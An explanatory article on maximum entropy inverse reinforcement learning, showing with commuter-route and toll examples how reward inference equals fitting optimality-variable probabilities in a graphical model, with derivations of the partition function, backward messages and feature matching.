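# Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning as learning optimality-variable likelihoods in a graphical model

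## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to find out?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's preferences from a record of situations and the agent's actions in them. The agent might be a taxi driver, a helicopter pilot or a shopper. The goal is to find a reward function, which expresses the agent's preferences by assigning a number to each action in each situation. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, framed the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Economists had studied a closely related problem, called dynamic discrete choice, since at least the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures and find that the mathematics is much the same.

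### The forward problem and the inverse one

Suppose a commuter drives to work every morning and can choose among three routes.

| Route | Toll | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Through town | €0 | 40 minutes |
| Ring road | €2 | 30 minutes |
| Motorway | €4 | 20 minutes |

The *state* s is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, here the car's position. An *action* a is a choice available to the driver in that state, such as which exit to take at a junction. The *transition dynamics* p(s′ | s, a) give the probability of each next state after an action. They are deterministic on a quiet road network, where a given exit always leads to the same street, but a drawbridge that is sometimes up would make them random. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

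The *reward* r_φ(s, a) is the number that the driver tries to accumulate. It depends on reward parameters φ, which in this example are two numbers that measure how much the driver dislikes losing a euro and losing a minute. A *trajectory* τ is the sequence of states and actions from the front door to the office, and R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along it. *Demonstrations* are recorded trajectories of the demonstrator, in this case the commuter. States, actions, dynamics and reward together make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice.

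The forward problem is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, given the two prices and the road map. Reinforcement learning is a family of trial-and-error methods for solving it. These methods work well where the reward is obvious, as in Rawat and Rust's example of chess, where a win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The inverse problem is to infer the reward from observed behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) describes the data as containing states, actions and next states, but no rewards. In the commuter example, the data are the GPS log, and the task is to infer the two prices from it.

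Learning the driver's reward has an advantage over copying the driver's turns, because a reward can apply in places the driver never visited. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a robot that has learned to turn right at a particular intersection has no guidance at one the expert never visited, whereas a robot that has learned to prefer high speed limits and few stop signs can apply that preference anywhere in the city. Arora and Doshi (2018) add in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a small change in the environment can make a copied policy useless without changing the preferences behind it.

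Economists also care about rewards, because they want to predict how people would respond to policies that nobody has tried. Denmark's tax on new cars has long been very high and has varied so little that past data cannot show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car buyers' preferences and used them to predict the effects of other tax rates. In those predictions, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel would make most citizens better off, raise total revenue and reduce carbon emissions. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

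### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose the commuter drives through town every day. Each step up in the table saves ten minutes for two euros, so the log shows that this driver values time at no more than €12 an hour. The log would be the same whether the driver valued time at €3 an hour or €11. The driver's choice also stays optimal if every reward is doubled. It even stays optimal if every reward is set to zero, a well-known problem in the field, because every route is then optimal. Longer records don't solve the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, a point they trace to Russell in 1998.

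The problem is worse when behaviour is inconsistent. If the commuter usually drives through town but sometimes takes the motorway, both routes can be optimal only if they tie. They tie only if the commuter values time at exactly €12 an hour (or all rewards are zero), but then the ring road ties too, and the model cannot predict which route the commuter will take. Real drivers are inconsistent in this way, so a usable method must account for behaviour that is good on the whole but not perfect.

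### Matching averages and assuming nothing else

In earlier work, Abbeel and Ng (2004) aimed to match the demonstrator's performance rather than recover the true reward weights. Their method uses *features*, measurable quantities that add up along a trajectory, such as euros paid and minutes spent. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, two drivers with the same average features earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. A learner that matches the demonstrator's averages therefore does as well as the demonstrator, even without knowing the weights.

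But many patterns of behaviour have the same averages. Say the commuter pays €1 and drives 35 minutes per morning on average. All the mixes below match both averages exactly.

| Mix of routes | Through town | Ring road | Motorway | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never the motorway | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Never the ring road | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0.56 |
| Maximum entropy | 61.6% | 26.8% | 11.6% | 0.90 |

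In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) kept the matching condition and chose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy it. Entropy is the average of −log p over the outcomes, and it measures how spread out a distribution is. This rule is the maximum entropy principle, which they took from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. The first mix in the table implies that the commuter never uses the motorway, but the averages don't support that. The last mix adds no preference beyond what the averages require.

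When transitions are deterministic, the resulting distribution gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(R(τ)). Trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and the probability falls exponentially as the reward falls. In the table, each step towards the motorway multiplies the probability by 0.434. A reward that falls by 0.417 per euro and doesn't depend on time produces exactly these figures. So does one that falls by 0.917 per euro and 0.1 per minute, so the commuter's reward is still ambiguous, though less than before. When transitions are random, the formula has to include their probabilities, and the right distribution is less obvious.

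In this model, the trajectories are random and there is a single reward. Arora and Doshi at one point describe the maximum entropy method as finding a distribution over reward functions, as do Gammelli and colleagues, but the equations that follow in both papers define a distribution over trajectories.

Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning puts the distribution on whole trajectories because modeling each turn separately can give equally good paths different probabilities. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths from A to B. A model that assigns probability turn by turn, according to the value of the best route after each turn, gives one path 50% and the other two 25% each, only because those two share their first turn. On the way back from B to A, the percentages are different. The maximum entropy model gives each path a probability of one third.

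"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tests the method on 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, whose GPS traces covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments, described by 22 features for road type, speed, lanes and turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. Predicting the fastest route gave 72.4%, and the best version of the turn-by-turn model gave 77.7%. The 1.1-point margin over the turn-by-turn model is statistically significant but small, so the method's cleaner mathematics is at least as strong an argument for it as its predictions.

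The formula also does not specify why the commuter is inconsistent. The commuter may be responding optimally each morning to private reasons not recorded in the log, such as an empty tank or an early meeting. Or the commuter may get a bonus for staying unpredictable, in proportion to the entropy of the policy. Kang proves that if the private reasons are modelled as suitably scaled random shocks and the bonus is scaled to match, the two accounts imply identical choice probabilities, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. Economists use the first account, and the second is another way of writing the maximum entropy model.

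### The vocabulary of probability models

A *conditional probability* p(A | B) is the probability of A among the cases where B holds. Say the commuter is running late on 20 mornings out of 100 and takes the motorway on 8 of those 20. Then p(motorway | late) = 8/20 = 0.4. If the commuter also takes the motorway on 4 of the other 80 mornings, p(motorway | not late) = 4/80 = 0.05.

A *graphical model* is a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity and an arrow wherever one quantity directly depends on another. The joint probability of all the quantities is a product of terms called *factors*, one for each node. Here an arrow runs from "late" to "route", and the probability of a late morning on the motorway is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. A trajectory has the same structure, with one factor p(s′ | s, a) for each transition. A factor can also be any non-negative weight, such as exp(R(τ)), as long as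 we rescale the products to sum to one.

The *likelihood* of a parameter value is the probability that the model gives to the recorded data when the parameter has that value. Suppose the log holds three mornings: town, town, ring road. With a parameter value of 0.417 per euro, their probability is 0.616 × 0.616 × 0.268, or about 0.102. With a value of zero, every route has probability one third, and the probability of the three mornings is about 0.037. The value 0.417 therefore has the higher likelihood. Fitting a model by maximum likelihood means finding the parameter value with the highest likelihood.

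A *hidden variable* is a quantity that is part of the model but not in the data. The GPS log records the route but not whether the driver was late. To get the probability of a motorway trip, we therefore sum over both possibilities, late and not late: 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12. This sum is the *marginal likelihood* of the trip. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the driver was late, given that they took the motorway, as 0.08/0.12, or two thirds. Ziebart and colleagues used the same rule to guess a taxi's destination from the first part of its route. A car heading west is probably not going somewhere in the east, because that would be a very inefficient start.

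The *partition function* is the sum of the weights exp(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories, and dividing each weight by it gives a probability. With a penalty of 0.417 per euro and none for time, the three routes have weights of 1, 0.434 and 0.189. Dividing each by their sum, 1.623, gives the percentages in the table. In a real road network, the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so computing the sum is the hard part of the method.

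Instead of the sum of the weights, we can use their average over a route picked at random, which is 0.541. This divides the sum by three and leaves the probabilities unchanged, provided that we also include each route's one-third chance in the numerator. We calculate the average in the same way as in the calculation about lateness, where we multiply a number for each possibility by the chance of that possibility and add up the results. If the weight of a route were itself a probability, say the probability that the trip earns the label "optimal", then 0.541 would be a marginal likelihood.

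The last term is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one distribution p is from another distribution q. It is the average of log(p/q), weighted by the probabilities in p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The divergence from the maximum entropy mix to a driver who picks each route a third of the time is 0.197. In the opposite direction it is 0.220. Because the order matters, minimising the divergence in one direction can give a different answer from minimising it in the other.

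Most work on reinforcement learning treats the reward as a signal outside the probability model, even when the environment is part of that model, and treats finding a good policy as a different kind of problem from inference. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) adds a node to each time step whose probability depends on the reward. He argues that once the model is specified, one only has to pose a query, because the objectives for learning and inference follow, and that the full range of approximate inference methods can then be used. But Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model of taxi drivers without any such node, using a formula in which the reward is simply a weight. What does one gain by treating the reward as a probability inside a graphical model?

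## How does a reward become the probability that a step is labelled optimal?

The construction labels every step of a trajectory as optimal or not, and the reward sets the probability that a step is labelled optimal. In a shorter version of the commuter's trip, with only two turns, somebody tosses a biased coin after each turn and labels the turn "optimal" if the coin lands heads. The chance of heads depends on the turn.

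| First turn | Chance of label | Second turn | Chance of label | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, into town | 0.8 | High street | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Left, into town | 0.8 | Back streets | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Right, onto the ring road | 0.5 | First exit | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Right, onto the ring road | 0.5 | Second exit | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Suppose 400 drivers pick every turn at random. About 100 follow each route, and on average 24, 8, 45 and 25 of them earn both labels. If we keep only these 102 drivers, 44% of them turned right and took the first exit, compared with 25% of all drivers. The remaining drivers look as if they prefer good routes, even though they chose at random. Inference in the graphical model performs the same selection, using exact probabilities instead of counts of drivers.

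### The graphical model and its posterior

Levine starts from the chain of states and actions, in which nothing refers to a reward. He therefore adds a node O_t, the *optimality variable*, to each step, with arrows running into it from s_t and a_t. It equals 1 if the step is optimal and 0 if it is not, and its probability is

p(O_t = 1 | s_t, a_t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t)).

The reward is therefore the logarithm of the label's probability. A reward of 0 makes the label certain, a reward of −0.69 makes it a fair coin toss, and a reward of −2.30 gives it one chance in ten. Given the states and actions, the labels are independent, so the probability that all T of them equal 1 is a product of exponentials, which is exp(R(τ)). Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, the distribution of trajectories given that every label is 1:

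p(τ | O_1 = … = O_T = 1) = p0(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z.

Here p0(τ) is the *reference distribution*, the probability of the trajectory under uniformly random actions, before conditioning on the labels. Z is the average of exp(R(τ)) over that distribution. In the example, Z is 102/400, or 0.255, which is the probability that both steps are labelled optimal when the driver acts at random.

If transitions are deterministic and every state offers the same number of actions, p0 is the same for every possible trajectory and cancels. What remains is a probability proportional to exp(R(τ)), the formula that Ziebart and colleagues fitted to taxi drivers. (When transitions are random, conditioning on the labels also changes the odds of chance events such as a raised drawbridge, which causes problems of its own.)

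The exponential follows from requiring that the chance that every step is labelled optimal depend only on a trajectory's total reward, though Levine concedes that it may look arbitrary. If f(r) is the chance of a label at reward r, then f(r_1)f(r_2) must be the same for all pairs of rewards with the same sum. The only continuous positive functions with this property are f(r) = c·exp(kr). The constant c shifts every reward by the same amount. The constant k rescales the reward, and Levine writes it as 1/α, where α is a "temperature". In the example, multiplying every reward by ten raises the best route's share from 44% to more than 99%.

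The word "optimal" is a little misleading, because the label depends only on the immediate reward. In the table, the left turn is labelled optimal more often than the right turn, even though the best route begins with the right turn. Levine and Koltun put the word in quotation marks in their 2013 paper, *Variational Policy Search via Trajectory Optimization*.

### Positive rewards, and a model without labels

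A probability can't exceed one, so the directed model needs r ≤ 0. A reward of +1 would give the optimal label a "probability" of e ≈ 2.72, and the absence of the label a "probability" of −1.72. Levine subtracts the largest possible reward from every reward, assuming a largest one exists. Every trajectory has T steps, so this lowers every total by the same amount and leaves the posterior unchanged.

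By the same argument, only the ratios between label probabilities affect the posterior, so their individual values mean little. If we halve both chances for the first turn, to 0.4 and 0.25, only 51 of the 400 drivers earn both labels, but the four routes keep the same shares among them. Subtracting a constant from each step's reward preserves these shares only if the trajectories have equal length. If one route takes two steps and another takes five, the subtraction penalises the longer route more. Adding three steps of waiting at the office to the shorter route fixes this, provided that we subtract the constant from those steps too.

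We can also avoid the requirement by using an undirected model, which allows any non-negative weight, instead of a directed model, which has to give each node a proper conditional probability. Levine gives O_t = 1 the weight exp(r(s, a)) and O_t = 0 the weight zero, though the weight for O_t = 0 doesn't matter because we always condition on O_t = 1. We can therefore delete the variable and attach the factor exp(r(s, a)) directly to the state and action without changing the posterior over trajectories. According to Levine, Ziebart used this form in 2010. It is a *conditional random field*, a model that describes some variables given others by multiplying weights and rescaling.

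Levine treats the choice between the two forms as a matter of notation. This is right for the posterior, so the label adds no new prediction about behaviour, but it does change the meaning of Z. With labels and non-positive rewards, Z is the probability of an event and lies between 0 and 1. Without labels, Z is a normalising constant, which can be any positive number when rewards are positive.

### Working backwards from the last step

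A trip with 20 two-way turns has more than a million possible trajectories. Levine avoids listing them by computing *backward messages*, the probabilities that all the remaining steps earn their labels:

β_t(s, a) = p(O_t = … = O_T = 1 | s_t = s, a_t = a).

The message for a state alone, β_t(s), is the average of β_t(s, a) over the available actions. At the last step β_T(s, a) is simply exp(r(s, a)). For earlier steps with deterministic transitions, where action a leads from s to s′,

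β_t(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)) · β_{t+1}(s′).

In the example, the two streets in town have label chances of 0.3 and 0.1, so the message for being in town is their average, 0.2. The message for being on the ring road is the average of 0.9 and 0.5, which is 0.7. Going back one step, the left turn gets 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the right turn gets 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Their average is 0.255, the same Z that we found by counting drivers. The calculation visits each state and action once per step, so the number of operations grows in proportion to the length of the trip instead of exponentially.

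Bayes' rule turns the messages into a policy. If |A| is the number of actions, then

p(a | s, O_t = … = O_T = 1) = β_t(s, a) / (|A| β_t(s)).

The selected drivers therefore turn left with probability 0.16/0.51, or 31%, and right with probability 69%. Those on the ring road take the first exit with probability 0.9/1.4, or 64%. Multiplying 69% by 64% gives 44%, as before. The formula doesn't use labels from earlier steps, because the present state already contains everything about the past that affects the future.

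The logarithms of the messages are the *soft values*, Q_t(s, a) = log β_t(s, a) and V_t(s) = log β_t(s). Taking logarithms of the equations above gives

Q_t(s, a) = r(s, a) + V_{t+1}(s′),

V_t(s) = log [ (1/|A|) Σ_a exp(Q_t(s, a)) ].

The first line is the Bellman equation of ordinary reinforcement learning, which defines an action's value as its reward plus the value of the state it leads to. The second line replaces the ordinary maximum over action values with a soft maximum, to which every action contributes and better actions contribute more. At the start of the example, the left turn has a soft value of −1.83, the right turn −1.05, and the state −1.37. If one action is far better than the others, the soft maximum approaches that action's value minus the constant log |A|.

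Levine's formula for V omits the factor 1/|A|, although he defines V as the logarithm of a probability. In the example, this omission replaces both averages with sums and gives the first state a message of 1.02, which cannot be a probability. It does not affect the policy, because the same constant appears in the numerator and the denominator.

The omission matters when some states offer more actions than others. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good paths, two of which share their first turn. Choosing at random at each junction gives those two paths a probability of 25% each and the third 50%. Equal rewards don't change these probabilities, so the labelled model has the same flaw as the turn-by-turn model. Using sums instead of averages gives each path a probability of one third. The labelled model can produce the same result if we add the logarithm of the number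 of available actions to the reward in each state. This is an example of Levine's more general point that the reward can absorb any prior over actions.

### What earlier authors meant by the binary variable

Levine dates the link between control and inference to 1960, when Kalman showed that his algorithm for smoothing noisy measurements also solves control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Toussaint (2009), in *Robot Trajectory Optimization using Approximate Inference*, traces the binary variable to Cooper and Shachter's 1988 work on inference in influence diagrams (graphs of decisions, chance events and payoffs) and to Dayan and Hinton's 1997 work. He writes that in these approaches the probability of the binary event was proportional to the reward or utility.

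Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, planned without a reward, by treating actions as hidden variables with prior probabilities and computing their posterior given that the agent reaches its goal within a set number of steps. Anyone who watches the agent can check whether it reached the goal in time.

Verma and Rao (2005), in *Graphical Models for Planning and Imitation in Uncertain Environments*, also conditioned on a goal state. Their graph has a node for the goal and a yes-or-no "reached" node, which equals 1 whenever the current state is the goal. They used the "reached" node to favour the shortest path, by making staying put likely only after arrival. They also used the same model to infer a teacher's goal from the teacher's behaviour. In terms of optimality variables, their goal condition is a final reward of zero at the goal and minus infinity everywhere else, so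 the final step is labelled optimal with probability 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere.

Their maze experiments show that the choice of query matters as well as the model. One query finds the most probable combination of actions and states, given success. The other finds the most probable actions, summing over the possible states. At a noise level of 0.02, plans from the first query reached the goal with an average probability of 0.619, and plans from the second with 0.633. At 0.1, the averages were 0.155 and 0.470. In one case, the first query returned a plan to move down once, right twice and then stay put. The second query's plan replaced the pauses with two more moves right, in case an earlier move failed.

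Toussaint and Storkey (2006) reintroduced rewards in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, objecting that Attias had to fix the number of steps in advance and that his plans did not maximise expected reward. Their binary variable is a reward event whose probability is the expected reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. To account for rewards over time, they let the process stop after a random number of steps T, with probability (1 − γ)γ^T, and allowed a reward event only at the final step. The probability of that event is (1 − γ) times the expected discounted return, in which a reward t steps away is weighted by γ^t. Maximising the likelihood over policies therefore solves the original decision problem, even in a random environment.

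Two other lines of work arrived at the exponential without an optimality label. Levine describes Todorov's 2006 class of decision problems, in which the agent in effect chooses the next state directly, and Kappen's work in continuous time with diffusion processes. Levine regards both as versions of the same graphical model. Ziebart also used no label. His factor was a weight on a state and action, and he used it to learn reward functions.

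Toussaint's 2009 paper has the construction in nearly its present form. At each step, a binary variable z_t equals 1 with probability exp(−c_t), where c_t is the cost of the step. Levine and Koltun adopted this definition and named the variable O_t. Levine's tutorial offers a unified treatment, which he does not claim is a fundamentally new view. In it, solving a decision problem means conditioning on the labels, and inverse reinforcement learning means learning their probabilities from demonstrations.

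### What the exponential buys, and what it costs

Toussaint and Storkey needed the random stopping time because, when each step's probability is proportional to its reward, the product of those probabilities doesn't depend only on the total reward. Suppose one route has rescaled rewards of 0.5 and 0.5, and another has 0.9 and 0.1. Their totals are equal, but if each step had its own label with those probabilities, both steps would be labelled optimal 25% of the time on the first route and only 9% on the second. If the probabilities are exponential in reward, routes with equal totals always have the same chance of every step being labelled optimal, so each step can have its own label.

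The exponential also helps with inverse reinforcement learning. Adding the same amount to every reward in a problem of fixed length doesn't change anyone's preferences, so it shouldn't change the predicted behaviour, and with the exponential it doesn't. If probabilities are instead proportional to rewards, rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 give odds of one to two, and adding 0.5 to both changes the odds to six to seven. This change is harmless when a planner only needs the best policy, as Toussaint and Storkey did, but it is a serious defect when inferring the reward from how often a demonstrator takes each route.

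The exponential also makes several objectives easy to combine. *Integration of Imitation Learning using GAIL and Reinforcement Learning using Task-achievement Rewards* (Kinose and Taniguchi, 2019) gives each step two labels, one for making progress on a robot's task and one for resembling an expert. The labels are independent given the state and action, so their probabilities multiply and the two rewards add in the exponent.

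Toussaint had a computational reason for using the exponential. The exponential of minus a quadratic cost is Gaussian, and Gaussian messages stay Gaussian as they pass through a linear system. He used this to plan reaching movements for a simulated humanoid robot with 39 degrees of freedom. In one of the test problems, variants of his algorithm converged in 3.2 to 3.6 seconds on average, compared with 6.0 for a standard method, and reached the same final cost. This is good evidence that treating control as inference is useful, though it depends on how well local Gaussian approximations suit the robot.

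Maximising the probability of the labels is no longer the same as maximising expected reward. Toussaint points out that the logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least as large as the average of the exponents, and usually larger. For example, a policy whose total reward is 0 or −4 with equal chances has about a 51% probability of having every step labelled optimal, compared with 37% for a policy whose total reward is always −1. Yet the second policy has the higher expected reward, −1 against −2. Levine and Koltun found that large costs (negative rewards) make the problem worse, because the objective then depends mainly on a policy's best case. They reduced the costs to a tenth over the first 50 rounds of training to bring the objective closer to average performance.

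In *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, Tolpin (2026) rejects the labels as "fictitious observations". The criticism applies to demonstrations too, since a GPS log contains no labels and the modeller assumes that they are all 1. Tolpin instead gives each policy a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected return. He compares the approaches in a single choice between two actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 with some probability and 0 otherwise. If the first action gives a reward of 1 half the time and the second never does, the first action's probability of being chosen is 65% under the labelled model and 62% under Tolpin's. The results differ because the labelled model averages the exponentials of the possible rewards, while Tolpin's takes the exponential of the average reward. If each action's reward were fixed, the two calculations would give the same answer.

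## Why does fitting those probabilities amount to maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning?

The probability of the labels given the states and actions is the wrong one to fit, because every label in a set of demonstrations equals 1. The labels in a demonstration τ all equal 1 with probability exp(R(τ)). Rewards can't be positive in the labelled model, so this probability is highest when every reward is zero. The best fit is therefore r = 0 everywhere, which makes every label certain but reveals no preference. Similarly, a spam filter trained only on spam gets a perfect score by marking every message as spam.

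Including the probability of the trajectory doesn't help. In *Lecture 23 Summary*, Gharooni (2025) writes the log-probability of a trajectory and its labels as a sum of terms for the transitions, the actions and the labels. If every label equals 1, the reward enters this sum only through R(τ), and the maximum is still at zero.

In the two-turn example, 400 drivers chose at random, and we kept the 102 who earned both labels. Somebody who sees only those 102 can learn nothing from their labels, which are all 1, but can learn from their routes. Equal numbers of the original drivers followed each route, yet 45 of the 102 took the ring road and its first exit, and only 8 took the back streets. The first route must therefore earn both labels about 5.6 times as often as the second, which matches the ratio of the original probabilities, 0.45 and 0.08.

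### Conditioning on the labels

Levine describes inverse reinforcement learning as "a learning problem, where the goal is to learn the CPD" (conditional probability distribution) p(O_t | s_t, a_t). The data are example sequences in which O_t is always true. Levine's objective is the probability of the demonstrated actions given these labels, which distinguishes his method from the degenerate one, although the description of the problem could also fit the latter.

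Writing O = 1 for "every label equals 1", the posterior that we already found with Bayes' rule is

p(τ | O = 1, φ) = p0(τ) · p(O = 1 | τ, φ) / p(O = 1 | φ) = p0(τ) exp(R(τ)) / Z(φ),

and taking logarithms gives

log p(τ | O = 1, φ) = log p0(τ) + R(τ) − log Z(φ).

The first term depends only on the environment and on random actions, so it doesn't affect the choice of φ. We fit the reward by maximising the average of R(τ) over the demonstrations minus log Z(φ). The degenerate method leaves out log Z(φ). Raising every reward towards zero raises R(τ), but it also raises Z(φ), because random trajectories are then labelled optimal more often too.

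The two terms that depend on φ combine into the logarithm of a ratio:

R(τ) − log Z(φ) = log [ p(O = 1 | τ, φ) / p(O = 1 | φ) ].

The numerator is the probability that the demonstrated trajectory receives all its labels, and the denominator is the same probability for a trajectory chosen at random. A good reward function makes the demonstrations much more likely than random behaviour to receive all their labels. If r = 0 everywhere, both probabilities are 1 and the logarithm of their ratio is zero, which is the score of a model that predicts random behaviour.

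In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) call the label an event and state the assumption behind this objective, which is that the recorded states and actions are samples from the model's distribution given that the event happened. If the event happens at every step, the result is inverse reinforcement learning, which needs full demonstrations. If it only has to happen once, examples of the desired outcome, such as pictures of an object in the right place, are enough.

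They also tested a simpler way to avoid the degenerate fit, by adding negative examples. They trained a classifier to distinguish successful states from states reached by a random policy, and used the classifier to define the reward. In one simulated task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a goal 3 metres away. Over five trials, it finished an average of 2.71 metres from the goal with the classifier and 0.64 metres with the event model. Negative examples from a random policy rule out r = 0, but they don't cover the states the robot reaches once it starts to learn. The event model instead compares the successful states with the current policy's behaviour.

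### The partition function as a marginal likelihood

The denominator in Bayes' rule is the probability of the labels when we don't know the trajectory:

Z(φ) = Σ_τ p0(τ) exp(R(τ)) = Σ_τ p0(τ) · p(O = 1 | τ, φ) = p(O = 1 | φ).

This is a marginal likelihood, like the probability of a motorway trip, which we found by summing over whether the driver was late. Here the labels are the data and the trajectory is the hidden variable. Statisticians usually choose parameters that make a marginal likelihood large. But in inverse reinforcement learning the trajectories are also data, so the marginal likelihood appears in the denominator, where a larger value lowers the likelihood of φ.

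The literature on maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning usually defines the partition function without labels. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) defines it as the integral of exp(R(τ)), written there with costs instead of rewards, over all trajectories that are consistent with the dynamics. Suppose that transitions are deterministic, the starting state is fixed, every trajectory has T steps and every state offers |A| actions. Then each trajectory has p0(τ) = 1/|A|^T, and

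Z(φ) = (usual partition function) / |A|^T.

In the two-turn example, the four weights add up to 1.02, and dividing by 2² gives 0.255, the same Z as before. The logarithms of the sum and of Z differ by T log |A|, which doesn't depend on φ. The same reward therefore maximizes both objectives, so fitting the label probabilities is the same as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

Without those conditions, the two methods can infer different rewards from the same demonstrations. In the earlier example, two of the three paths from A to B share their first turn. If drivers use each path a third of the time, the maximum entropy model fits this perfectly with equal rewards. In the labelled model, equal rewards would make the separate path twice as probable as each of the others, so the fit gives that path a reward that is log 2, or 0.69, lower, even though the drivers may not prefer the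 other two.

Differences in length have a similar effect, because random actions are less likely to produce any particular long route than any particular short one. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express this as a choice of reference distribution. The maximum entropy model uses the environment's dynamics alone, while a related method, relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, also includes the action probabilities of a baseline policy. They note that the two agree for a uniform baseline policy if all trajectories have the same length. (The number of actions must also be the same in every state, or the problem with the three paths returns.)

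As before, adding the logarithm of the number of available actions to the reward of each step removes both discrepancies.

### A driver who dislikes tolls

To illustrate the fit, suppose a driver has three routes, with 0, 1 and 2 tolls. The reward is r = −θ × (number of tolls), where θ, the only unknown, measures how much the driver dislikes a toll. In ten recorded trips, the driver takes the free route 7 times, the one-toll route twice and the two-toll route once, for an average of 0.4 tolls per trip.

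A random driver takes each route with probability one third, so

Z(θ) = (1 + exp(−θ) + exp(−2θ)) / 3.

The objective is the average reward of the demonstrations, −0.4θ, minus log Z(θ).

| θ | Average reward of demonstrations | log Z | Objective | Average tolls in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.200 | −0.418 | 0.218 | 0.68 |
| 1.06 | −0.424 | −0.716 | 0.292 | 0.40 |
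| 2 | −0.800 | −0.956 | 0.156 | 0.15 |
| 3 | −1.200 | −1.048 | −0.152 | 0.05 |

The degenerate method uses only the second column, so it gives θ = 0, which implies that the driver doesn't mind tolls. Allowing negative values of θ would make the estimate even worse, implying that the driver likes tolls without limit. The correct objective has its maximum at θ ≈ 1.06, where Z ≈ 0.489. At that value, a trip with one toll gets its label with probability 0.35, a trip with two tolls with probability 0.12, and a random trip with probability 0.489. At θ = 3 the objective is negative, so the model predicts these ten trips worse than random choice would.

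The fitted route probabilities are about 0.68, 0.24 and 0.08, compared with observed shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. One parameter can't reproduce all three shares exactly, but a reward function with a separate value for each route could. If the free route has a reward of 0, the other two rewards would be log(2/7) ≈ −1.25 and log(1/7) ≈ −1.95. The second toll would then reduce the reward by less than the first, but ten trips are far too few to establish that.

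The fit also depends on the data only through the average number of tolls per trip. A record of 6, 4 and 0 trips with zero, one and two tolls gives the same θ as a record of 8, 0 and 2, because the average is 0.4 in both.

### The gradient and feature matching

With millions of possible trajectories we can't tabulate the objective, but we can improve φ step by step by following its gradient. The gradient of log Z is

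∇ log Z(φ) = (1/Z) Σ_τ p0(τ) exp(R(τ)) ∇R(τ) = Σ_τ p(τ | O = 1, φ) ∇R(τ),

which is the average of ∇R(τ) under the current model. The gradient of the objective is therefore the average of ∇R(τ) over the demonstrations minus its average under the model. In the toll example, ∇R is minus the number of tolls, so the gradient is the model's average number of tolls minus 0.4. At θ = 0 it is +0.6, because random drivers pay more tolls than this driver does, and θ should increase. At θ = 2 it is −0.25, and θ should decrease.

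If the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(τ) = φ · f(τ), then ∇R(τ) is the vector of features f(τ). The gradient of the log-likelihood is zero exactly when the model's average features equal the demonstrator's. This is Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching condition, which Ziebart and colleagues combined with maximum entropy.

Fitting the label probabilities also selects the right distribution among all those that match the averages. Suppose we look for the distribution p that matches the average features and has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from p0. Using Lagrange multipliers φ for the matching conditions and μ for the condition that probabilities sum to one, we set the derivative with respect to each p(τ) to zero:

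log p(τ) − log p0(τ) + 1 − φ · f(τ) − μ = 0.

Solving for p(τ) gives p0(τ) exp(φ · f(τ)) times a constant, which is the posterior of the labelled model, with the reward weights φ as the multipliers. If p0 is the same for all trajectories, the divergence from it is a constant minus the entropy of p, so minimizing the divergence maximizes the entropy. Snoswell and colleagues use this argument, with their own reference distribution, to replace what they regard as a heuristic derivation for random transitions.

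The toll example confirms the connection numerically. The fitted distribution has an entropy of 0.807, which is 0.292 below the entropy of random choice, log 3 = 1.099. The highest value of the objective in the table is also 0.292. Maximising the likelihood and maximising the entropy are thus two forms of the same problem, with the same solution and, apart from a constant, the same optimal value.

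For linear rewards, the matrix of second derivatives of log Z is the covariance matrix of the features under the model. A covariance matrix never has negative eigenvalues, so log Z is convex and the objective is concave. Any local maximum is then a global one, and gradient ascent with suitable steps can't get stuck on a worse solution. (Both Ziebart and colleagues and Snoswell and colleagues call the log-likelihood convex, which is true of its negative.)

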